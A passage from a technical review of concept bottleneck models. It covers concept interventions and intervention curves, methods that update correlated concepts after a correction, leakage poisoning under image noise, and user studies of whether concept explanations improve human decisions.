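| Rule for concept combinations that never occur | None until such an input arrives |
| Split of the weight between black wings and black tail | Different concepts, same combined contribution |
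| Reliance on chewing teeth or on the absence of stripes | A different reason |
| "Red light" score that detects pedestrians | Same words, but false |

Comparing lists of top concepts misses the last kind, because two models can have the same list while their scores measure different things. Such a comparison can also exaggerate instability. If one model relies on "paws" and another on "claws", Feng and colleagues' count treats them as two concepts, though a user might consider the explanations nearly the same. For concepts that almost always occur together, a developer could show the combined contribution, which in the crow example stays at +4 however training splits the weight.

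When equally accurate models really do rely on different concepts, someone has to choose between them. Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage because a user who distrusts a concept such as "jungle" as evidence for deer can switch to a model that relies on it less. They also warn that developers could pick whichever model gives the most convenient explanation, and recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

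## Changing concepts to test their effect on the class

If a black bill is the reason for the prediction "Black-billed Cuckoo", then changing the bill score should affect the prediction. An intervention tests this by replacing a concept score with its true value, leaving the rest of the model unchanged and recomputing the class. Researchers repeat this over a whole test set, correcting one concept per image, then two, then more. They plot class accuracy against the number of corrected concepts to get an intervention curve.

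The true values normally come from the dataset's labels, so every correction is right and none is forgotten. In real use, people decide for themselves whether to correct anything, as the participants did in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). The order of corrections also affects the results. Some researchers choose concepts at random, and others start with the concept whose probability is closest to 50%. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), five corrections brought one bird model to 87.9% accuracy when the most uncertain concepts came first, but to 76.1% in random order. Curves from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

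| Curve | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | True concept values move the totals towards the right class | On CUB, the species-wide labels also give away the species |
| Flat | The label predictor relies mostly on something else, such as a side channel | The scores were already right, so corrections change little |
| Falling | The label predictor uses the scores for something other than the named concepts | The corrected values are unlike those in its training data |

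Even a steep rise is an average over many concepts and classes, and some of the associations behind it may be wrong.

The cuckoo model that had swapped its two bill scores, and their weights to match, shows how a curve can fall. It correctly identified the Black-billed Cuckoo, by 2.4 to 0.1. If a birdwatcher now enters the true values (black bill 1, yellow bill 0, white underparts 1), the Black-billed Cuckoo scores −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 and the Yellow-billed Cuckoo scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the model picks the wrong species. Correcting the concepts reveals a fault that could not be seen from class accuracy.

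### The first intervention curves

Koh and colleagues made this test a standard part of research on concept bottlenecks. On knee x-rays, corrections helped every model except the one with poorly aligned scores. They always corrected the x-ray concepts in the same order, which they had worked out using separate validation images. Accuracy also improved substantially on CUB, but only when they corrected several groups of attributes. They corrected a bird part's attributes only if the part was visible in the picture.

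The training method affected how much corrections helped. On x-rays, the independent model started slightly worse than the sequential and joint models but was the best of the three after all ten corrections. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which it also receives after a correction. Corrections helped less when a single linear layer computed the grade instead of a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

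Changing a concept is also difficult in models that use unbounded scores, because no particular number corresponds to "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a bird model on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the percentile rule can also backfire, because confirming a concept lowers its score if that score is already above the 95th percentile. The size of the change also matters in other models. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), mildly increasing the scores of the concepts present gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and preserving correct ones. Changing random concepts by the same amount is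 a useful control. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that lowering random scores hardly affected the model's confidence in its wrong predictions, so the effect of lowering selected scores came from the choice of concepts.

### Replacing every score with the true concepts

The strictest version of the test replaces all the concept scores at once, as Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) did in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* They used three vision-language models, CLIP, ViLT and ALBEF, to score CUB photographs on bird attributes, and trained a linear label predictor on each model's scores. Then they replaced the scores with each species' true concept values.

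| Source of the scores | Species accuracy with these scores | All scores replaced | Only the scores of present concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.6% | 8.0% | 32.9% |
| ViLT | 40.1% | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| ALBEF | 44.6% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

A linear layer trained on the true concepts reached 98.0% accuracy, so those concepts contain enough information to identify the species. The layers trained on machine scores could not use that information. They did much better when the researchers left the scores of absent concepts unchanged, so they must have been relying on scores for attributes that the birds don't have.

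Part of the fall may come from the change of scale alone, which could distort the totals of a layer that was trained on graded similarities and never given zeros and ones. The weights suggest that this is not the whole explanation. For each species, Yun and colleagues took as many of the largest weights as the species has true concepts. In the layer trained on true concepts, 96.5% of these weights belonged to the right concepts, compared with 37.6% in the layer trained on CLIP's scores.

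The same replacement helped on MIT-States, which labels photographs with an object and its condition, such as "ripe apple". For CLIP, a summary measure of accuracy on familiar and new combinations rose from 6.9 to 30.0 out of 100. Yun and colleagues attribute the difference from the bird results to the number of concepts, because each MIT-States class has only two, while a bird species has many. Associations learned from CLIP's scores are therefore not always wrong, though 30.0 is still far below the 99.9 of a layer trained on true concepts.

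Disagreement between CLIP and people cannot explain every case in which correcting concepts lowers accuracy. Park tested Label-Free CBM on CIFAR-10 and used CLIP's own yes-or-no labels as the true concept values. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.1% after ten corrections and to 77.8% after fifty. A hard CBM given the same corrections rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. Park also retrained the models after shuffling the concept labels among the training images of CIFAR-100. The hard CBM's accuracy dropped to 1%, which is chance, but Label-Free CBM still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

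### Combinations that no image could have

Correcting one concept and leaving the others unchanged can produce a description of an impossible bird. If someone sets "yellow bill" to 1 and the "black bill" score stays at 0.9, the scores describe a bill that is both yellow and black. The label predictor was probably never trained on such a combination, so its prediction is weak evidence about how it uses either concept in ordinary pictures.

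Koh and colleagues avoided this within each group of attributes by correcting the whole group, as if the user had been asked for the colour of the bill. But related concepts can belong to different groups. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model gets wrong. A user who corrects it to "yellow" would also expect the crown to be yellow, but a standard CBM leaves the crown score unchanged.

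One remedy is to add a second network that revises the remaining scores after each correction, as *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does. Another is to fill in uncertain concepts based on which concepts usually occur with the corrected ones. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) proposed this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, after finding that models can miss even simple relations between concepts. In their handwritten-digit data, each digit always had its own colour, but for 13% of the concepts, a concept embedding model's vectors failed to match a digit with its colour.

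### Updating the other concepts

Three kinds of model learn these relations as part of the bottleneck. The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts in a fixed order:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

A correction to the 50th concept directly affects only the 51st and later concepts. To update the first 49, the model has to draw many complete combinations of concept values and give more weight to those that fit the correction. In experiments by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, this model took 15 times as long as a standard CBM to process the test images.

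Their own stochastic CBM treats the unbounded concept scores as random numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution. For each image, a network predicts the average score $\mu$ of every concept and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the scores vary together. Let $S$ stand for the corrected concepts and $R$ for the rest. If the correction moves the scores in $S$ to $z_S$, the averages of the others become

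$$\mu_R' = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(z_S - \mu_S).$$

The model sets $z_S$ to whichever point in a 99% confidence region around its prediction makes the user's answers most probable. When the user corrects only one concept, this always moves the score by 2.58 standard deviations toward the user's answer.

Suppose the warbler's average score is −1 for "main colour yellow" (a probability of 27%) and −0.5 for "yellow crown" (38%). Both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When the user confirms the main colour, its score rises by 2.58. The crown's score rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, from −0.5 to 1.56 (83%). The label predictor receives "yes" for the main colour and samples yes-or-no values for the crown from its updated distribution.

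### Latent Class CBMs

Park objects that the stochastic model updates the other concepts from a chosen score and not from the user's answer itself. An uncertain concept has a large standard deviation, so correcting it causes a large jump that can push other concepts the wrong way. Park's latent class model avoids the intermediate score. It assumes that each image belongs to one of $K$ typical appearances, called latent classes, which nobody labels and which differ from the classes that the model predicts. Within a latent class, the concepts are independent. If $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of latent class $k$ for image $x$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ the probability of concept $j$ within it, then

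$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}.$$

A correction changes only the probabilities of the latent classes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}, \qquad L_k = \prod_{j \in S} p_{kj}^{c_j}\,(1-p_{kj})^{1-c_j},$$

where $L_k$ is the probability of the user's answers within latent class $k$. The new probability of any other concept is $\sum_k \pi_k' p_{kj}$. This update is exact under the model and needs neither sampling nor a search for suitable scores.

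Park illustrates the idea with earrings and necklaces. People who wear one often wear the other, but neither causes the other, since both go with dressing up. In this example with invented probabilities, the model cannot tell at first whether a person is dressed up:

| Appearance | Probability at first | Earrings | Necklace | Probability once the user confirms earrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed up | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
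| Casual | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The probability of a necklace starts at 0.5. When the user confirms the earrings, the starting probabilities of "dressed up" and "casual", both 0.5, are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1. This gives 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of a necklace then rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the user had ruled out earrings, it would have fallen to 0.26.

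Park's results on CUB, with the most uncertain concepts corrected first, were:

| Model | Species accuracy, no corrections | After five corrections | Average over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic CBM (amortised) | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Latent Class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

"Amortised" means that the stochastic model predicts a new matrix $\Sigma$ for each image. The autoregressive model reached 69.2% without corrections in the experiments of Vandenhirtz and colleagues. The latent class model was also faster to correct, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds for a batch of 512 images, compared with about a second for the stochastic model.

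CUB is an unusually favourable test for all of these models. The species-wide labels allow only 200 different lists of concepts, and eight yes-or-no answers could ideally single out one of them. A few correct answers therefore narrow down the species considerably, whatever the photograph shows. The latent class model also outperformed the stochastic one on two datasets whose concept labels came from CLIP, with averages over the curve of 84.5% against 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 51.0% against 48.5% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections, which fits Park's objection.

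A wrong answer also spreads to other concepts. When Park made 20% of the answers on CUB wrong and the models treated every answer as correct, the latent class model averaged 82.3%, slightly less than the hard CBM's 83.0%. When its update took the error rate into account, it averaged 93.7%, because it gave less weight to answers that didn't fit the others. The best result for any other model was 84.0%. In practice, someone would have to estimate how often users are wrong.

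Updating the other concepts makes corrections more useful but makes the curve harder to interpret as a test of individual links between concepts and classes. If correcting "black bill" also raises the score for "black wings", the predicted class may change because of the wings. Measuring the effect of the bill's own weight requires holding the other scores fixed, even if this produces unusual combinations of concepts.

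### Side channels that corrections do not reach

Unnamed activations in the side channel can keep the predicted class unchanged no matter how many concepts a user corrects. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the Gaussian to include these activations, so that correcting a concept also updates the ones that vary with it.

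Their model used 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 20 unnamed activations. Before any corrections, it identified the species correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic CBM without a side channel. With all 22 concepts corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear classifier that received only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the side channel still contributed information after the corrections.

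Marcou and colleagues then increased the number of unnamed activations to 500 and left out Espinosa Zarlenga's training term for class errors after corrections. The intervention curve became almost flat, although the concept scores were about as accurate as before. Updating the activations was therefore not enough to keep this model correctable. With the term, the curve rose about as steeply for 500 activations as for 20. Marcou and colleagues also caution that the concepts and activations may vary together across images without being linked in the matrix for any single image. A correction then barely changes the side channel.

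### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most valuable when an image is too noisy for the model but a person can still make out the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by adding black and white specks to images. In a standard CBM, correcting every concept led to the same accuracy on noisy and clean images. Each correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed number, so once every concept has been corrected, nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor.

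Concept embedding models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected. The vector for a corrected concept still comes from the noisy image. It carries extra information that improves accuracy on ordinary images but is unreliable on noisy ones, and correcting the concept doesn't remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and they found similar problems in models with side channels.

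They propose a minimum standard. After someone corrects a set of concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. Their own model, MixCEM, aims to meet it by splitting each vector into a fixed part $\bar v_i$, the same for all images, and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \bar v_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

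The superscript stands for "present" or "absent", and $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability in bits. The image-dependent part vanishes at a probability of 50%, where the entropy is 1, and keeps 92% of its size at 99%, where the entropy is 0.08. This weighting relies on the observation that noise makes concept predictions less certain. Training also drops image-dependent parts at random and penalises the class errors the model makes when it uses only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

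On clean images with a quarter of CUB's attribute groups, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate and a concept embedding model 74.4%. Corrupting 5% of the pixels cut these figures to 29.7% and 24.1% before corrections, leaving much accuracy to be regained through corrections. On noisy animal pictures with few concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher. Its accuracy curves stayed near or above the minimum standard on most datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the curve for faces, where the researchers suspect errors in the concept labels.

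The advantage also held when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues made a version of CUB in which each species appears against one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. Without corrections, an ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used these images with an incomplete concept set and corrected every concept. MixCEM was then over 10 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to respond to corrections.

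MixCEM does not always regain its full accuracy on unfamiliar images when the concept set is incomplete. No one can correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable. The design would also offer little protection if a network predicted concepts wrongly but with high confidence.

### What the original prediction used

An intervention replaces the encoder's score for a concept with a value the user sets. Once a user has corrected every concept in a model without a side channel, the prediction is $f(c)$, which doesn't depend on the encoder $g$. Suppose two models share a label predictor trained on true concepts. One encoder detects the bill's colour from the bill itself, while the other classifies the species and infers the bill's colour from that. If the two encoders give the same scores, the models have identical intervention curves, even though only the first model's explanations are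 true.

Koh and colleagues stress that they change a value inside the model, not the concept in the world. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists correcting a predicted concept and editing the input to add or remove a concept as separate kinds of intervention. Only editing the input, as Goyal and colleagues did by recolouring bars, also tests the encoder.

A side channel leaves a similar gap. A model might choose between the two cuckoos by the sign of a total, with a positive total meaning the Black-billed Cuckoo. In one photograph, a "black bill" score of 0.1 with a weight of 5 adds 0.5, a "yellow bill" score of 0 adds nothing, and the unnamed activations add 3. If a user sets "yellow bill", which has a weight of −5, to 1, the total falls from 3.5 to −1.5 and the model switches species, as it should, even though the unnamed activations supplied six-sevenths of the original total.

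Training can make a model respond to corrections in this way by penalizing errors that remain after them, but that penalty doesn't require the uncorrected prediction to depend on the concepts. A model can also become correctable without a concept loss, as Espinosa Zarlenga's network with 22 overwritten units did. To measure how much the original prediction depended on the side channel, one must leave the concept scores unchanged and replace the unnamed activations, as Debot and Marra do.

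## How well people use concept explanations

Outside simulations, people reading an explanation may misjudge the picture, overlook a concept or ignore the model. Researchers have studied whether people find explanations plausible, can use them to predict the model's output, and make better decisions with them.

A birdwatcher may find "black bill" a sensible reason for "Black-billed Cuckoo" without being able to say what the model would predict if the bill were hidden. Even someone who can predict every output of a model gains nothing by relying on it when it is wrong.

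### Judging plausibility

The human ratings of LaBo's phrases and the comparisons in CBX-Bench measured plausibility. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) includes a similar test of its automatically named features. Raters saw a feature's name and the twelve images that activate it most, then judged whether the images share a recognisable concept and whether the name describes it.

In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) could only partly reproduce the original results and found that many active features did not match their names. They then trained the features further, moving each one closer to CLIP's text vector for its name. People in their user study found the new concepts significantly more interpretable, but the model lost a little accuracy.

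Such ratings help identify bad names. But a feature's twelve strongest images show little about what a medium score means in an ordinary photograph, and raters can approve a name without learning whether the feature affects the class prediction.

### Predicting the model's output

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 crowd workers could predict a model's output. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which concepts were present. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

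| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often a participant's answers gave the model's class the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts lead to the model's class, so scores fell below 100% only because participants misjudged concepts. Results varied widely between participants, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage over examples.

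They also asked participants how many concepts they wanted to see, and showed them that longer explanations match the model more often. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

### Decisions about emails and sparrows

Neither kind of test shows whether explanations improve decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow.

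Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of them correctly. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose bird pictures that showed all the relevant body parts to avoid the usual problem with CUB's species-wide labels.

Each participant received one of four levels of support. One group had no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch these concepts on or off to see whether the label changed.

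| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none (p = 0.043 for the label, p < 0.001 for fixed concepts and p = 0.002 for editable ones). For sparrows, both kinds of concept support were significantly better than none (p = 0.016 and 0.005), but the label alone was not (p = 0.51). All p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

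The most informative test compares concept explanations with the label alone, and that difference was not significant in either study. Even the significant gain on sparrows may not come entirely from the model's explanations, because the instructions for the concept groups listed the six features and the species each one indicates. The other groups saw only three example pictures of each species. A group with the feature list but no model would have shown how much the list alone helps.

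### Catching the model's mistakes

Overall accuracy mixes two kinds of item. If $a$ is a group's accuracy when the model is right and $b$ its accuracy when the model is wrong, the overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.8\,a + 0.2\,b.$$

Someone who always follows the model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and scores 80%. A low $b$ is a sign of over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice, and a low $a$ is a sign of under-reliance, where they reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on AI-assisted decisions, lists both as objective measures, separate from the trust people report.

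For the sparrows, this formula gives estimates of the values of $b$ that Bogani and colleagues don't report. The estimates, marked "about", could be off by 4 or 5 points because the published figures are rounded.

| Support (sparrows) | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

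All three kinds of support significantly improved people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with support seem to have done worse than people without it, but none of these differences was significant after correction (the closest was fixed concepts against no support, p = 0.058). The fixed concepts apparently made people follow the model more often, whether or not it was right. This helps when the model is right 80% of the time, but it is not the purpose of an explanation.

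Results were better for emails. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Perhaps this is because people know enough about emails to recognise a bad reason, while few can tell two sparrow species apart without help.

### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). The rest mostly used the feature as intended. Participants in the editing groups, including those who made no edits, changed 22% of the model's wrong concept values and 9% of its right ones for emails, and 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones for sparrows.

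Editing concepts was associated with more accurate answers only for sparrows. Participants answered correctly for 88% of the pictures where they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited a concept, accuracy in the sparrow group with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049), and is the main evidence for their conclusion that concept bottlenecks can outperform support without explanations. However, people chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers didn't exclude equally passive people from the label-only group, because nothing in that group's task would identify them.

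Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. This is only a partial answer, since extra care might matter more for unfamiliar birds, where success depends on examining small details, than for emails. Comparing everyone assigned to each group avoids the problem, and that comparison gave 83% for editable concepts and 79% for the label alone (p = 0.64).

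The sparrow study also lost participants unevenly. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and 9 were in the group with editable concepts. To keep the groups large enough, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. Analyzing only those 400 did not change the results.

### Confidence and trust

On emails, the type of support made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their answers. On sparrows, the only significant difference in confidence was between participants with editable concepts (median 4 out of 6) and those without support (median 3).

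Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups with support. In both studies, however, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. This result comes from one of eight questions and from the same self-selected participants. Still, it would make sense for people to think less of a model after seeing it miss an obvious striped chest.

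An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data is consistent with this. When the model's label was right but some of its concepts were wrong, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to reject the label more often as the number of concept errors grew, while people who could edit them did not. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), although neither was significant by itself and no picture had more than two concept errors.

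*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gave dermatologists a system that names the features behind its diagnosis and shows where they are. The dermatologists trusted it more than a system without explanations and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Greater trust and confidence are improvements only if the dermatologists are also right more often.

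### Smaller studies with doctors and card players

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found such an improvement in a later experiment. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with a plain AI system and then with one that explained its diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or roughly half an image more diagnosed correctly per doctor. With explanations, 34 doctors did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The doctors saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

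The researchers also tracked the doctors' eye movements. Doctors fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental load. Doctors may therefore have to put the most effort into explanations in the cases where they most need to weigh them.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two smaller studies in which people could edit concepts. In the first, 12 skin specialists each diagnosed ten images with the help of a model that used 22 concepts. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly, and the specialists were right 78.3% of the time. No specialist worked without the model or without its concepts, so the study doesn't show whether either helped.

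The specialists agreed with the model's diagnosis on 81.8% of the images where they edited no concepts, and with its original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they made edits. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing protects people from trusting a model too much. But doctors probably edit concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

The second study had 104 blackjack players in eight groups of 13. A model suggested each move, and its concepts described the cards on the table. Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the suggestion:

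| Model (accuracy in testing) | Suggestion only | Suggestion and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate (98.9%) | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate (81.3%) | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which can detect only an improvement. It would probably not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Letting players edit concepts added no significant benefit, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did.

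These studies also show how human edits differ from simulated ones. With the skin model and the less accurate blackjack model, edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's own answers improved only in blackjack. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts. Another reason may be that about half of the specialists' edits and two-thirds of the players' edits were not corrections but other adjustments, often made to see how the model would react. Bogani and colleagues add that the interface used sliders for concepts that are either true or false, so players may not have known what a value in between meant.

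### Models with hundreds of concepts and classes

Participants in the email and sparrow studies saw at most six concepts and two classes, whereas a standard CUB model has 112 concepts and 200 species. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, each additional concept took people about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking 112 concepts would take more than two minutes per photograph. People also missed over 40% of the concepts present when the list had only 32.

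A display can show only the few concepts that contribute most, but then users can't check the others. For example, they wouldn't notice that the model had failed to detect a striped chest if that concept wasn't shown.

Correcting the model is also harder when there are more classes. If there are only two sparrow species, anyone who rejects a wrong label has found the right one. A user who rejects one of 200 labels still has to find a better one among the other 199, which requires knowing how the concepts count for and against each candidate. Participants in the sparrow study knew which species each concept favoured, which is far simpler than comparing weights across 200 classes.

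Explanations might still help more in such tasks. Bogani and colleagues point out that people would be less sure of their own answers and so have more to gain, but they would also have more concepts to deal with. They recommend concept models for tasks that people find difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify and users are willing to interact. These conditions rest on a comparison of two studies that differed in many ways, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

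### How an unfaithful explanation can persuade

People can't see the model's calculation, so they usually check an explanation against the picture. If a bird in the picture has a black bill, "black bill" looks like a good reason for the prediction, whether or not it affected the score.

Chanda and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for heat maps. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a doctor finds a suspicious feature there, the doctor will assume the system used that feature. They call this confirmation bias and argue that naming the feature solves it. The doctor then knows which feature the system is supposed to have used, but still has to trust that the score measures that feature.

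In the sparrow study, the concept encoder learned "brown crown" and "buff nape" from CUB's labels, which describe the colour of the top of the head and the back of the neck. To make the names easier to interpret, the researchers displayed these concepts as "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers, and "warm-coloured eyebrow". People who saw the concepts were still more accurate than people without support, so better decisions don't prove that the names describe what the scores measure.

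To detect persuasion without faithfulness, a study has to vary what the scores depend on while keeping the explanations equally convincing. The bird models that Yan and colleagues trained with and without region terms would be suitable, since they differed mainly in whether their scores came from the named body part. Researchers could randomly assign each participant to one of the models and let them study its explanations of ordinary photographs. They would then show new photographs with the bill recoloured or covered, and ask whether the model's prediction would change. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

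| What the "black bill" score depends on | Participants expect a change | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| The bill | 80% | 78% |
| The bird's general look | 80% | 10% |

The two groups find the explanations equally believable, but only the first group has learned how its model works. Ratings of plausibility or trust would not show this difference, and neither would decisions about unedited photographs.

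Another group could receive placebo explanations, which list features of the predicted species taken from a field guide instead of the model. If these improve decisions as much as the real explanations do, the benefit comes from knowing about birds. Participants should also answer both before and after seeing the model's advice, so that researchers can count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one with each kind of explanation.
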